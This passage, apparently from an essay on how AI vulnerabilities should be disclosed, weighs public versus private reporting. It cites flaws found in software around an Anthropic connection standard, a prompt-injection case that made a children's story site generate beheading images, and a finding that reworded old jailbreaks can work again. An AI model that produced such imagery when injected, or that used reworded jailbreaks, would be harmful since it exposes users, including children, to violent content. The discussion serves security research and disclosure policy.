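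Evidence that publicity speeds up fixes can be hard to interpret. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports on flaws that Alt Security found in software built around a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI systems to other programs. Vendors had released fixes for the five flaws that the company had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. Publicity may have hurried the vendors, or Alt Security may have waited for those five fixes before publishing, as careful researchers usually do. These were also ordinary software flaws, which developers can usually repair more completely than jailbreaks.

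Some flaws have no fix, so people outside the AI developer also need to know about them. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. Someone used prompt injection to make it produce pictures of beheadings. The participant wanted people building such products to know about the attack because, without a fix, there were some applications they shouldn't build. A private report to the company that made the underlying model would not have reached them.

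Publication also lets outsiders check whether a company has dealt with a known problem. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully addressed a class of automated attacks described in a 2023 academic paper, and thought the company's work on classifiers was relevant. He could ask this only because the attack method was public.

Private reporting is also a poor substitute for learning from techniques that other testers share openly. Newcomers can't study reports that only a developer's staff can read, and people who break models for fun may lose interest if nobody else sees their results. Developers could preserve some of the learning by publishing old reports once the technique no longer works on any current model. They would have to test rewordings first, since Shen and colleagues found that small changes could revive an old jailbreak.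 For models that people have already downloaded, there may never be a safe time to publish, because the old version stays vulnerable on every computer that has a copy.
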